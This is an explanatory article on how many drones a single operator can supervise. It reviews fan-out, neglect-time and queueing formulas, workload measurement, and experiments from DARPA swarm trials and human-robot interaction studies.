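# How many drones one operator can command as swarms grow from dozens to hundreds

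## What does it mean for one person to command a drone swarm?

A drone swarm is a set of drones that coordinate with one another to carry out a mission. The hundreds of drones in a light show are not a swarm by this definition, because each follows a preprogrammed route. GAO's *Drone Swarm Technologies* (2023), a short briefing from the audit agency of the US Congress, puts the size of a swarm at three to thousands of drones. Many swarms mix aircraft with small ground robots.

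The operator is the person who directs the drones during a mission. The number of drones per operator has risen quickly in trials. In the mid-2010s, a team of two in an American research project had fifty aircraft in the air at once. In November 2021, at Fort Campbell in the United States, one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, who built the Fort Campbell system, report both figures in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023).

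Robert Tollast writes in *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, that nobody has used swarms on a meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields. He prefers to call today's technology "Single Operator, Multi-Platform". The phrase "one operator, many drones" can therefore describe quite different jobs.

### Three forms of control

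In the simplest arrangement, each drone has its own pilot, so flying twice as many drones at once takes twice as many pilots. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone, the small attack type common in Ukraine, watches the drone's camera feed and steers by hand. Richard Drake writes in *One Operator, Many Platforms*, a 2026 guest commentary for RUSI, that most of the cheap, expendable drones in the war still work this way.

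An operator can also switch among several drones, letting software fly the long, uneventful part of each route and stepping in where the mission needs skill or judgement. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Multi-drone control* (2026) describes such a system for cargo drones. The operator marks an area on a map, and the software calculates collision-free routes for all the drones. The operator then switches between drones with a click and flies by hand only in the last minutes. One battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of using the system, but the ministry does not say how many drones each operator controlled, so the gain could come as much from extra flights as from saved labour.

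Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian unit that flies heavy bomber drones, does something similar. According to Euromaidan Press' *One pilot, five bombers*, a target can lie 35 to 60 kilometres from the launch site, more than 25 minutes each way, so a pilot who flies the whole route spends most of the mission in transit. The unit instead assigns up to five bombers to one pilot, who connects to each for a few minutes to line up the strike. If each connection lasts five minutes, handling five bombers in sequence takes 25 minutes, about as long as one bomber needs to reach its target. This is still separate control, in which the pilot gives each drone its own commands in turn. Researchers use the term fan-out for the number of robots one person can operate at once with acceptable performance.

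In collective command, the operator gives one command to a whole swarm, or to a group within it, and the drones or their software divide up the work. The command usually starts a tactic, a predefined group behaviour such as surveying a building. Julie Adams, a roboticist who studied the operators in the Fort Campbell exercise, compared the job to an American football quarterback's, who selects a play and makes small adjustments to it. She told Oregon State University that the commanders did not drive each vehicle, because with that many vehicles "a single human can't do that".

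These forms describe what an operator is doing at a given moment better than they describe products. An operator may send sixty drones off with one command and then spend two minutes on a single drone that has stopped responding. Whenever operators turn to a single drone like this, they are back to separate control. Barca (2026), in *A review of human swarm interaction*, expects operators to move back and forth between supervising the swarm and taking part in its low-level decisions.

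### What the software has to do

Collective command depends on software that does what the pilots used to do. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how this labour is divided in CCAST, a system that came out of a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. For example, the operator can point at a building and ask for a survey of its exterior.

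A central program, the dispatcher, first turns the request into instructions for particular drones. It selects drones that are close to the building and carry the right cameras, forward-facing for the walls and downward-facing for the roof. The operator can choose the drones instead, which gives more control but takes more time. Each drone then plans its own route and revises it as it meets obstacles. The drones travel above the rooftops, then descend among trees and power lines to do their work.

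Several methods together keep the drones apart. For some tactics, the dispatcher assigns vehicles so that their paths do not conflict. For others, the vehicles track one another's positions and avoid collisions on their own. Mission planners also assign groups to different regions, which lowers the risk of a collision on the way to and from the launch area. When a drone's battery runs low, another can replace it without a new command. If the tactic fails completely, a synthetic voice alerts the operator.

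All of this depends on a radio network, which is a weak point. CCAST's vehicles communicated through a base station and lost contact whenever a building blocked the line of sight. Taranta and colleagues, who built a rival system for the same programme, point out that two drones side by side could not exchange positions unless both had a link to the station, which raised the risk of a collision. Their design let vehicles pass messages directly to one another.

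### Workload, overload and underload

Workload is the demand that a task places on a person's mental, sensory and physical capacity. Adams and colleagues divide it into five components: cognitive, visual, auditory, speech and physical. Tasks compete most when they draw on the same component, so an operator who watches two screens is worse off than one who watches a screen and listens for an alarm, even if the total demand is the same.

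Overload is workload above the level at which performance is expected to suffer. Underload is having so little to do that attention drifts, which can easily happen to someone supervising drones that mostly operate autonomously. Between the two, a rise in workload need not hurt performance, because a person with spare capacity can work harder.

One of the two ways researchers measure workload is to ask operators to rate it. The standard questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, published by Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland in 1988, which collects ratings on six scales, including mental demand and frustration. There are also shorter versions, such as the ratings that commanders in the DARPA exercise gave every ten minutes. Ratings are easy to collect and widely accepted, but Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that their main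 drawback is that people give them after the fact. Software meant to relieve an operator in the middle of a crisis needs a measure that is available immediately.

The other way to measure workload is to record signals from the body, such as variation in heart rate, brain activity or pupil width. The method that Adams and colleagues used takes several steps to turn such signals into a workload score. Wearable sensors record measures such as heart rate and posture, and a meter records the noise in the room. The program takes thirty-second stretches of these data and calculates how high each measure is, how much it varies and whether it is rising or falling. A separate neural network then estimates each component of workload from the results, except for visual workload, which comes from a model of the task and not from the operator's eyes. The program combines the five components with equal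 weight into one score. A score of 60 or more counts as overload, and the threshold for underload is 25.

Those thresholds call for caution because they come from earlier laboratory work, and the neural networks were trained on data from people supervising a single simulated remotely piloted aircraft, not a swarm. Stress also raises heart rate, even when the task hasn't become harder. The researchers tried to limit that effect by tracking both the level and direction of several signals. A score above 60 is evidence of strain but does not mean that the operator made a mistake.

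### Why the number matters

Armed forces care how many drones one operator can command, first of all because people are scarce. An FPV strike team typically needs three to six people, including a pilot, a navigator, a technician and someone to guard them, Resilience Media reports. At that rate, flying 200 drones at once would take 600 to 1,200 people, and Ukraine trained only about 5,000 operators in all of 2025. In Defense One's *The Army wants drones that understand ‘commander’s intent’* (2025), US Army Brigadier General Travis McIntosh likewise calls four soldiers for a single drone ambush "the wrong math" and says he wants drones that soldiers fly "by command, not by pilot". Only one of those four soldiers flies the drone, though, so better drone software would not necessarily free the other three.

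Speed is another motive. In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU, 2026) opened a $100 million prize for software that lets a commander direct a fleet in plain language instead of through menus. The general in charge of the effort spoke of acting "at increased speed and tempo". By November the Pentagon was promising that the software would cut operator workload and make forces more responsive, but it had not yet released results from the competition (Newsroom America, *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets*, 2026).

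A pilot who steers by hand needs an unbroken radio link, and jamming cuts it. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Stepanenko, 2025) lists escape from jamming among the reasons Russia and Ukraine want drones that can operate without a pilot. Drake, writing for RUSI, adds that fewer operators near the front means fewer transmissions for an enemy to find. But the link also carries information back to the operator, so a drone that keeps operating without it may do so without anybody knowing what it is doing. Barca warns that delays on the channel make it hard for the operator to understand the swarm's current state, and that jamming makes this a major problem in military use.

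People concerned with human control of force also worry about this number, because an operator with 200 drones may be authorising attacks on the strength of a summary, while a pilot with one drone at least has the target on the screen. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes human oversight as still critical in decisions to engage a target. The American prize announcement asks that the human always keep "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". Neither requirement gets easier to meet as the swarm grows, and Barca still considers meaningful human control of swarms a significant unsolved challenge.

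### A test for the ceiling

Whether collective command really lifts the limit on drones per operator is something an experiment could settle, at least in principle. Take one trained person and one mission. Run it with 20 drones and then with 200, and record three things:

- the operator's workload, from ratings and body signals
- mission performance, such as the share of buildings searched or the time to find a target
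- the operator's knowledge of what the drones are doing, which the experimenter can check by stopping the mission and asking.

The mission has to stay the same as the swarm grows. An army with 200 drones will usually give the operator a bigger job than an army with 20, and then nobody can tell whether the extra strain comes from the drones or from the job. If collective command removes the limit on how many drones one person can command, then workload, mission performance and the operator's knowledge should all stay roughly level. If workload and performance stay level but knowledge falls, the limit is still there but hidden, and it will show when the operator has to step in to handle a problem the software cannot resolve.

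All three are worth recording because one can change without the others. Hunt and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones, in four colours, flying across a map. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and the viewers had to name its colour and rate their workload from 1 to 7. When the swarm grew or shrank by two drones from one clip to the next, the ratings depended on the direction of the change, but accuracy barely differed. When it grew or shrank by eight, accuracy fell after an increase and rose after a decrease, but the ratings no longer showed the earlier difference. Anyone relying on the ratings alone would have missed the loss of accuracy. The swarms had at most 24 drones and the viewers gave no commands, so the study tested keeping track of drones rather than running a mission.

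A swarm can also finish a search while its operator has only a vague idea of which drones did what, if the software assigns the drones, steers them and replaces the ones that fail. Some displays leave out this detail deliberately. Showing a swarm as a heatmap can lower workload because it omits the individual drones, but operators often want to see them when they have to find a fault. CCAST's designers faced the same trade-off. Their largest scenarios contained too many objects to show at once, so they let the commander hide whole classes of them.

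## How many separately controlled drones can one person manage?

An operator who controls drones separately attends to each in turn and then starts again, as the Ukrainian bomber pilots do. The number of drones one person can manage this way depends on how long each one needs attention and how long it can then go without it. In the early 2000s, computer scientists at Brigham Young University in Utah turned this into a formula, which researchers still use to decide how many drones to give one person.

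### From two durations to a ceiling

Interaction time (IT) is the time the operator spends on one drone each time it needs attention. Neglect time (NT) is how long the drone can then work on its own before its performance drops below a chosen threshold, such as progress towards the goal at half the best possible speed.

Suppose an operator needs 30 seconds to instruct a drone, which then works alone for 300 seconds. Each cycle lasts 330 seconds and the drone takes up 30 of them, about 9% of the operator's time. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this share the robot attention demand:

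robot attention demand = IT / (IT + NT)

At 9% each, eleven drones use up all the time the operator has. Fan-out is therefore the inverse of attention demand:

fan-out = (IT + NT) / IT = NT/IT + 1

Counting visits gives the same answer. While the first drone works alone for 300 seconds, the operator can visit ten others for 30 seconds each. The "+ 1" is the first drone, which needs attention again just as the tenth visit ends. With a twelfth drone, every drone would go 30 seconds past its limit.

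The formula was meant for ground robots. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) applied it to aircraft too, reasoning that growing autonomy would move their operators from flying one vehicle by hand to supervising several.

An operator managing the maximum number of drones has no time for anything else. If talking on the radio and studying video take up a fifth of the operator's time, that person can manage eight drones instead of the eleven in the example.

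### What it would take to reach 100

For a fan-out of 100, neglect time has to be 99 times interaction time. If the drones still work alone for 300 seconds, the operator has about 3 seconds for each visit. If each visit still takes 30 seconds, the drones have to work alone for almost 50 minutes.

Three seconds is very little time, because the operator spends most of each visit thinking. Before giving a command, the operator has to notice which drone needs help, recall what it was doing and work out what it should do next. *Fan-out* (Olsen and Wood, 2004) found that when people ran several robots, expressing the command took up a minor part of the time. Faster menus or a better joystick would shorten only that part.

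A neglect time of 50 minutes is hard to reach for a different reason. Every routine interruption counts against it, including battery charging. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) simulated an inspection fleet in which the operator had to relaunch each drone after charging about once every nine minutes. Software would have to take over that job and every other small one before the neglect time could come near 50 minutes.

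A longer neglect time does not always help. Olsen and Goodrich point out that slowing a robot down lengthens its neglect time, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but the robot also takes longer to reach its goal. More autonomy can even raise the attention demand if it makes instructions harder to write. Their example is a robot that works alone for a long time but accepts orders only in formal logic, which the operator could spend a long time composing.

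### Activity time instead of neglect time

Neglect time was hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first put simulated robots at random places, gave them random goals and timed how long each robot kept making progress. Users actually left the robots alone for much less time, because they saw dead ends coming and stepped in early. They also gave the robots short tasks because they did not trust them with long ones.

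Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time (AT), which runs from the moment a robot receives a command until it stops making progress or receives another command. Their version of the formula is:

fan-out = AT / IT

Activity time includes any period in which the robot is working while the operator is still busy with it, and neglect time does not. Someone driving a car is steering it nearly all the time it moves, so the car has plenty of activity time and almost no neglect time. Olsen and Wood connect the two measures with an overlap, O, the share of the interaction during which the robot is also active:

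AT = O × IT + NT

If the drone in the example keeps flying while it receives instructions, O is 1 and activity time is 330 seconds. Dividing by 30 gives a fan-out of 11, the same as before. If the drone has to stop and wait, O is 0, activity time is 300 seconds and fan-out is 10. The operator can still manage 11 drones in that case, but one is always idle. The newer formula, unlike the older one, leaves that idle drone out of the total.

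### Racing simulated robots

The most direct way to measure fan-out is to keep adding robots until the team stops getting more done. That takes many trials, so Olsen and Wood instead gave people more robots than anyone could use and counted how many were active on average.

They could not time an interaction that happens mostly in someone's mind, so they divided activity time by the measured fan-out and called the result interaction effort. This let them test the formula. If it holds, interaction effort should be the same for robots of different ability when people use the same screen and controls.

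The task was to search a maze whose contents stayed hidden until a robot reached them. Paid volunteers who worked alone often did not try very hard, so the experimenters held races with cash prizes for the top three places. Each competition had eight people, and in the first two, everyone ran eight races with 18 robots and 10 targets. There were three types of robot: "simple" robots drove straight at their goal and stopped at the first obstacle, "bounce" robots deflected off obstacles but got stuck in dead ends, and "plan" robots could see a short way ahead and choose a path.

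| Robot type | Obstacle density | Mean fan-out | Mean activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bounce | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Plan | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

In the denser maze, the plan robots stayed active about three times as long as the simple ones, and people kept about three and a half times as many running. Reducing the number of obstacles raised the plan robots' fan-out from 5 to 9. Interaction effort did not differ significantly between robot types in either maze, as the formula predicts.

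In a third competition, people used a smaller display and had to scroll around the maze. Effort rose by 25% to 46%, depending on the robot, and the fan-out of the plan robots fell from 5.1 to 4.0. The display therefore affects how many robots one person can manage, even when the robots stay the same.

In the fourth competition, the most relevant to large fleets, Olsen and Wood varied the speed of the robots, since a faster robot runs into trouble sooner. When the bounce robots went five times as fast, fan-out dropped from 4.4 to 1.6, as expected, but interaction effort also fell, from 3.5 to 2.5. Olsen and Wood attribute the drop in effort to the smaller number of active robots, which left people with less to monitor and fewer switches to make. By the same logic, interaction time should grow with the fleet. A visit that takes 30 seconds with eleven drones would then take longer with 100,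 and the calculation above would be too optimistic.

The races are a limited test of the formula because effort is calculated from fan-out rather than measured independently. They show only that activity time and fan-out rise together. With eight people in each competition, a moderate difference in effort could also have gone undetected. The simulated robots never crashed, so people would have trusted them more than real ones, as Olsen and Wood acknowledge.

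### Neglect-tolerance curves

*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) presents a method for estimating fan-out without running large teams. The method needs data on only one robot at a time, and it replaces the single figure for neglect time with two curves.

The neglect impact curve shows a robot's expected performance after the operator turns away. It drops almost vertically for a robot steered by joystick and is flat, though often at a lower level, for a fully autonomous robot. The interface efficiency curve shows performance after the operator returns. Performance may keep falling for a few seconds while the operator works out what the robot is doing, and then it climbs.

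The curves form a sawtooth when joined end to end. A horizontal line across it at the lowest acceptable performance determines both neglect time, which is how long the operator can stay away, and interaction time, which is how long the robot takes to recover. Lowering the line lets the operator stay away longer, although recovery may then take longer too. A robot therefore has no single fan-out, and any figure for drones per operator depends on how poorly each drone is allowed to perform, whether or not that limit is stated.

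To draw the curves, the experimenters had to make people neglect a robot for a known time. They had 40 students guide simulated robots through mazes in ten-minute sessions. Each student worked with a robot for as long as seemed useful, then clicked a button to leave it. The software blocked any return to that robot for a randomly chosen period, between 5 and 60 seconds depending on the type of control. Meanwhile, the student guided a second robot or did two-digit sums. These tasks kept the student's mind off the first robot, so the recovery curve included the time needed to remember what the robot was doing.

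The program calculated performance at each moment by comparing the robot's progress toward its goal with the progress it could have made at top speed. The students used three types of control: a joystick, an instruction for the next intersection ("turn left"), or a series of points on a map. In moderately complex mazes, robots following map points still performed at about 40% of capacity after 30 seconds of neglect, while robots under the other two types of control were at or near zero. To keep a joystick robot at an average of 30% of capacity, a student had to attend to it almost constantly, so its fan-out was close to one.

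The researchers repeated the exercise with a real robot in a condemned building, with eight students and the video game Tetris as the secondary task. The robot reached higher performance when students directed it from one intersection to the next, but its performance also fell faster when they looked away. Performance declined more slowly when students used map points, even though the robot's imprecise estimate of its own position sometimes put the points in the wrong place. Similarly, the drone that performs best under close supervision may be the wrong one for an armed force to buy in large numbers.

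### Teams of different robots

Fan-out in its basic form applies to identical robots. For a mixed team, *Towards Predicting Robot Team Performance* (Crandall, Nielsen and Goodrich, 2003) adds up its members' attention demands. If the sum is more than 1, the robots need more time than the operator has, so the team is infeasible.

The 2005 paper compares durations instead. Each robot's neglect time has to be long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. This can rule out a team that passes the first test. For example, a scout drone might need 10 seconds of attention and then be left for up to 30, while a cargo drone needs 60 seconds and can be left for 240. Their attention demands are 25% and 20%, so together they need less than half of the operator's time. But whenever the operator spends a minute on the cargo drone, the scout goes unattended for twice its 30-second limit.

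Crandall and colleagues tested whether the curves could predict how a real team would perform. They measured the curves with 13 people, then gave teams of three simulated robots to 24 others. Some robots took an instruction for the next intersection, while others planned their own route to a marker placed anywhere on the map. The experimenters ran all four possible teams, from three of the first kind to three of the second, in worlds of three difficulty levels. Each session ended when the robots had collected nine goals.

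In the easier worlds, the predicted completion times were close to the observed ones. The method also ranked the four teams almost correctly throughout, which is what a designer needs to choose between them. But in difficult worlds with the less capable robots, people finished much faster than predicted. They stationed the robots in different parts of the map, waited for a goal to appear near one of them and ignored the rest. The prediction assumed that every robot had its own job, but in this game any robot could collect any goal.

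This supports the method only for small teams. The experiment used three robots, far fewer than the eleven in the worked example or a fleet of 100, so it could not test for problems that appear only in larger fleets.

### Applying the formula to drones

Xu and colleagues used fan-out, which is activity time divided by interaction time, to choose fleet sizes for a simulated building inspection. Operators had three jobs: relaunching a charged drone (about 5 seconds), taking over a drone that had lost its satellite position (38 seconds), and planning a new route (51 seconds). They expected each drone to need 0.4 takeovers and 0.4 new routes in a seven-minute mission. On average, then, a drone needed about 25 seconds of attention every 263 seconds, for a fan-out of 10.6.

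Each drone takes 9.4% of the operator's time, which limits fan-out, the number of drones one operator can manage, to 10.6. More than half of that time is spent on new routes. If the drones never lost their position, fan-out would rise to about 17. The study's design determined how often they lost it, so the 10.6 figure reflects the simulator as much as the operators.

Six experienced pilots then flew the mission with 5, 10 and 15 drones. They covered an average of 39.6 inspection points per drone with five drones, 38.2 with ten and 32.1 with fifteen. The totals were about 198, 382 and 482 points, so total coverage kept rising beyond the supposed ceiling on fleet size, though the last five drones added much less than the five before them. Operator overload may not be the only reason, because the buildings had only 532 points and the largest fleet was running out of points to inspect.

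Most of the decline in the pilots' knowledge of their drones came below the calculated ceiling of 10.6 drones. The experimenters paused the mission and asked how many drones had stopped, why, and how many would stop soon. On a scale from 0 to 1, the pilots averaged 0.86 with five drones, 0.63 with ten and 0.61 with fifteen. Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 as an upper bound and consider five to ten drones a practical range, which is sensible, although six pilots are too few to determine it precisely.

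Other estimates are similar. Taranta and colleagues cite earlier work in which one operator could command eight to twelve robots. *Enabling Human Interaction with Bio-Inspired Robot Teams* gives a range for existing military systems, from three or more people for one Predator drone to one person for ten or twelve Tomahawk missiles. The number each person could manage jumped where operators stepped in only when they objected, instead of approving each action, because they had fewer decisions to make.

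The formula can also give numbers above a dozen. *Reverse to Advance (2026)* applies it to robots that practise a task by themselves and call for a person when they need help. In four tasks, a robot worked for 1,030 to 2,472 seconds for every 21 to 45 seconds of human intervention. Ten such robots would keep one operator busy 8.5% to 31% of the time. Dividing the first duration by the second for each task gives a ceiling of about 33 robots per operator for the most demanding task and 118 for the least demanding. These multi-robot figures are extrapolated from tests of one robot at a time, and the paper warns that averages don't limit how many robots might call at once.

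### Assumptions that fail for swarms

Crandall and colleagues call robots independent if none can do another's job and none affects how well another performs. Drones in a swarm coordinate by definition, so they are not independent. Coordination sometimes reduces the operator's work. CCAST's automatic battery replacements, for example, save the operator a visit. Dependence can also add work. If a stalled drone blocks the route of several others, one fault can require four visits.

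The formula also assumes that the operator deals with one robot at a time. Collective command deliberately breaks this assumption. If an operator launches 20 drones with 30 seconds of instruction, each drone takes a second and a half of the operator's time, half the time per drone that a fan-out of 100 required in the example. The assumption holds again whenever the operator returns to controlling drones separately.

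The derivation assumes that visits follow one another without gaps or overlaps, so no drone waits in a queue. Separately controlled drones can come close to this if the operator staggers their launches. Drones in a swarm often have problems at the same time, because jamming or a gust of wind can affect dozens in the same minute, even when average demand is low. Researchers disagree on whether irregular timing raises or lowers the limit. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* used mathematics and simulation to examine variable interaction and neglect times and different rules for choosing the next robot, and found that the largest manageable team was always at least as big as fan-out.

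In a study with people, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Fan-Out Revisited*, found instead that the two most common fan-out models overestimated how many robots a person could handle. They blame a further assumption, that the operator knows how long each robot can be left alone. People misjudge this even for a single robot. With a swarm, it is unclear whether the operator should judge neglect time for each drone or for the group, since a building survey can continue acceptably while one of its drones is lost.

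## Why do operators manage fewer drones than the formula predicts?

In the example that gave a fan-out of 11, the operator reaches every drone at the exact moment it needs help. Real operators often arrive late. They may be busy with another drone or may not have noticed the problem, and they then need time to understand it. They also misjudge how long they can leave a drone alone. These delays and misjudgments can lower the number of drones one person can manage, although in at least one experiment people managed more robots than the formula predicted.

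### Time spent waiting

Cummings and Mitchell, who had carried the formula over from ground robots to aircraft, also added the time that drones spend waiting for the operator. They distinguished three kinds of wait time (WT):

- interaction wait, while the operator is dealing with the drone but has not yet told it what to do
- queue wait, while the operator finishes with another drone
- awareness wait, while the drone needs help and the operator has not noticed.

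Interaction time already includes the interaction wait, so only the queue wait and the awareness wait go into the new formula:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

The drone in the example needs 30 seconds of attention and then works alone for 300 seconds. If it also waits 30 seconds in each cycle, fan-out falls from 11 to 6 (300/60 + 1).

To find out how long drones wait in practice, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew their planned routes by themselves. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened, answered a commander's questions and, in most versions of the planning software, armed and fired the weapons. The four versions ranged from a plain table of times to software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Each person did two half-hour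 sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13.

Awareness wait was the longest, averaging 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction wait and 35 seconds for queue wait. It made up 63% of all waiting in the calmer session and 72% in the busier one. It typically occurred when an operator forgot a drone that was circling its target and waiting for the order to fire, or let one fly into a threat area without trying to redirect it.

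Adding these waits to the formula reduced predicted capacity in the busier session by 36% to 67%, depending on the planning aid. The drop was 36% with the software that fired by itself, so lost awareness still reduced capacity by more than a third when the operator had few routine actions left. Another version highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested moving an attack to a different time. People who used it became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that their drones queued as long as those of people who had only the table.

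Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The awareness wait is also inferred. The software recorded it whenever a drone needed help and the operator was doing nothing, so the log can't distinguish someone studying the map before acting from someone who had not noticed the drone.

The formula counts every second a drone waits as a second of the operator's time. That is reasonable for awareness wait, when the operator is losing time. But it double-counts queue wait, because the operator spends those seconds helping another drone, and the formula already counts them as that drone's interaction time. If all the waiting in the example happened in the queue, an operator with six drones would be busy for only 180 of every 360 seconds.

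### A test with two to eight robots

*Developing Performance Metrics for the Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) compared both formulas with people's actual performance. Twelve people directed teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots, which had eight minutes to fetch objects from an unmapped maze. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a given city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for recognising a target on video. The score was the number of objects fetched minus the number of robots still in the maze at the end.

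People did best with four to six robots. They collected more objects as the team grew to six robots, but larger teams did not collect more than that. They also lost far more robots with a team of six than with a team of four. The times in the table are measured averages in seconds, and the last three columns are calculated from them.

| Robots | Interaction time | Neglect time | Wait time | Basic fan-out | Fan-out with waiting | Operator busy |
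|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.2 | 22.3 | 8.7 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 74% |
| 4 | 16.9 | 36.6 | 26.9 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 84% |
| 6 | 15.8 | 44.7 | 45.0 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 90% |
| 8 | 15.7 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 4.3 | 1.6 | 93% |

The basic formula gives a number in the right range only with the data from eight robots. The version that includes waiting gives steadier estimates, but it puts the limit below two robots, even though people clearly got more done with four. Two likely reasons for the low estimate are double counting and the fact that waiting did little harm in this game. A robot that had reached its goal could sit there safely, and four robots that each waited a third of the time still collected more than two robots that waited less than a fifth of the time.

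Wait time also rose almost eightfold between two robots and eight. Because it depends on the size of the fleet, a designer cannot measure it with a small team and use the result to predict the wait in a large one. Interaction time fell slightly, although Olsen and Wood's races had suggested that interactions would get longer in a bigger fleet.

Some of that loss came from operators choosing the wrong robot to help. Crandall and Cummings's fuller analysis of the experiment, *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (2007), used simulation to estimate which robot the operator should have attended to at each point. The more robots operators had, the less often they chose the right one.

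### Switching from one drone to another

Cummings and Mitchell call the work of recalling a drone's situation "cognitive reorientation." They suspect it matters but could not measure it, because their software recorded when someone selected a drone, not when that person understood its situation. Crandall and Cummings estimated that operators took about 1.7 seconds to choose the next robot, regardless of team size, but operators still have to understand the robot's problem after choosing it.

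If reorientation adds 10 seconds to each 30-second visit in the example, fan-out drops from 11 to 8.5. This correction applies only if the 30-second figure was measured with an operator who had one drone. The neglect-tolerance curves of Crandall and colleagues already include reorientation time.

Switching may also explain why it is hard for a computer to manage an operator's attention. In the simulations in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, a team surveyed an area much faster when a scheduling rule chose which robot the operator helped next than when the operator helped robots in the order they needed it. In *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues tested the idea on people, who searched a simulated building for victims and rescued broken-down robots.

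The first experiment produced usable data from 30 participants, each controlling six robots. Some sessions had no alarms, some showed every broken robot at once, and some showed only the oldest problem until the operator had solved it. All the breakdowns were equally hard to fix, so the order in which operators fixed them should not have mattered. Over a 15-minute session, the delays before operators selected a broken robot added up to 933 seconds when they saw every alarm, 1,120 seconds when they saw one at a time, and 1,210 seconds with no alarms. Only the difference between showing all alarms and showing none was statistically clear.

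In the second experiment, 30 people had eight robots with four kinds of fault, some quicker to repair than others. The computer could now help by putting the shortest job first, which gets the most repairs done. Yet people who chose the order themselves fixed 17.8 faults, against 17 with the shortest job first and 15.7 in order of arrival. They also missed more victims who had appeared on camera, 15 against 13 and 11, so choosing the order may have taken attention away from the search. The number of victims found did not differ across the three methods.

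Lewis and colleagues suggest that when the computer picks the robot, the operator doesn't know the robot's surroundings and has to work them out from scratch. They also allow for a simpler explanation, that people ignored advice that conflicted with their own plans. The experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Another way to make switching easier is to let operators look at stored images when it suits them, instead of watching live video from every robot. This had reduced the time pressure of switching in an earlier study, raising hopes that it would help with larger teams. Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search*, tested it with 4, 8 and 12 robots. Overall performance was very similar with both methods, though operators marked victims slightly more accurately with live video.

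### Why delay climbs so steeply

When drones need help at irregular times, they form a queue for the operator, who can help only one at a time. The simplest model of such a queue assumes that requests arrive at random, take a random length of time to handle and are handled in order of arrival. It gives the average delay as a function of utilisation, the share of the operator's time spent working.

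Suppose a new call finds, on average, L others ahead of it, including the one in progress. Each takes an average of IT, so the new call waits L × IT and is over after (L + 1) × IT. The average number of calls present equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by how long each one stays. So L equals the arrival rate × (L + 1) × IT. The arrival rate multiplied by IT is the utilisation, written ρ, which leaves L = ρ(L + 1), or L = ρ/(1 − ρ). The average delay is therefore:

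queue wait = IT × ρ / (1 − ρ)

With 30-second visits, a drone waits an average of 30 seconds when the operator is busy half the time, 70 seconds at 70% utilisation, 270 seconds at 90% and 570 seconds at 95%. Each further percentage point of utilisation adds more waiting than the last because the operator has less free time to clear a backlog.

That version assumes an endless supply of callers. In a real fleet, a drone that is already waiting cannot call again, which slows demand. Applying the same assumptions to a fixed fleet of the drones in the example gives these averages:

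| Drones | Operator busy | Queue wait per cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 35% | 10 seconds |
| 6 | 52% | 19 seconds |
| 8 | 66% | 33 seconds |
| 11 | 84% | 64 seconds |
| 15 | 96% | 137 seconds |
| 20 | almost 100% | 271 seconds |

With 11 drones, the maximum the formula predicts, each drone waits more than a minute per cycle even though the operator is free 16% of the time. The operator is free only when no drone needs help, and can't save that time for later. Beyond 15 drones, the operator has almost no free time, and each additional drone makes all the others wait nearly half a minute longer.

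### A limit of 70 per cent

Designers often leave some of the operator's time free, usually by limiting utilisation to 70%. Cummings and Mitchell cite several earlier studies, including one by Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. In the example, a 70% limit allows eight or nine drones.

Queueing theory makes a limit somewhere below 100% of the operator's time plausible, but 70% is not a special threshold, because delay rises smoothly there. The right limit depends on how long a drone can wait. *Reverse to Advance*, which estimated the load from robots that practise on their own, gives an example of a light load. On its most demanding task, each robot needed a total of 42 seconds of help for every 1,365 seconds of work, so its ten robots would occupy the operator for 31% of the time. Even if all that help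 came in a single visit, the average wait in the simple queue would be only 19 seconds.

Crandall and Cummings's results fit poorly with a strict 70% rule. In their best teams, the operator was busy roughly 84% to 90% of the time. Even with two robots the figure was 74%, because people used their spare time to adjust routes the robots could have followed unaided. Measured utilisation therefore includes optional work, so a high figure does not necessarily mean operators have reached their limit.

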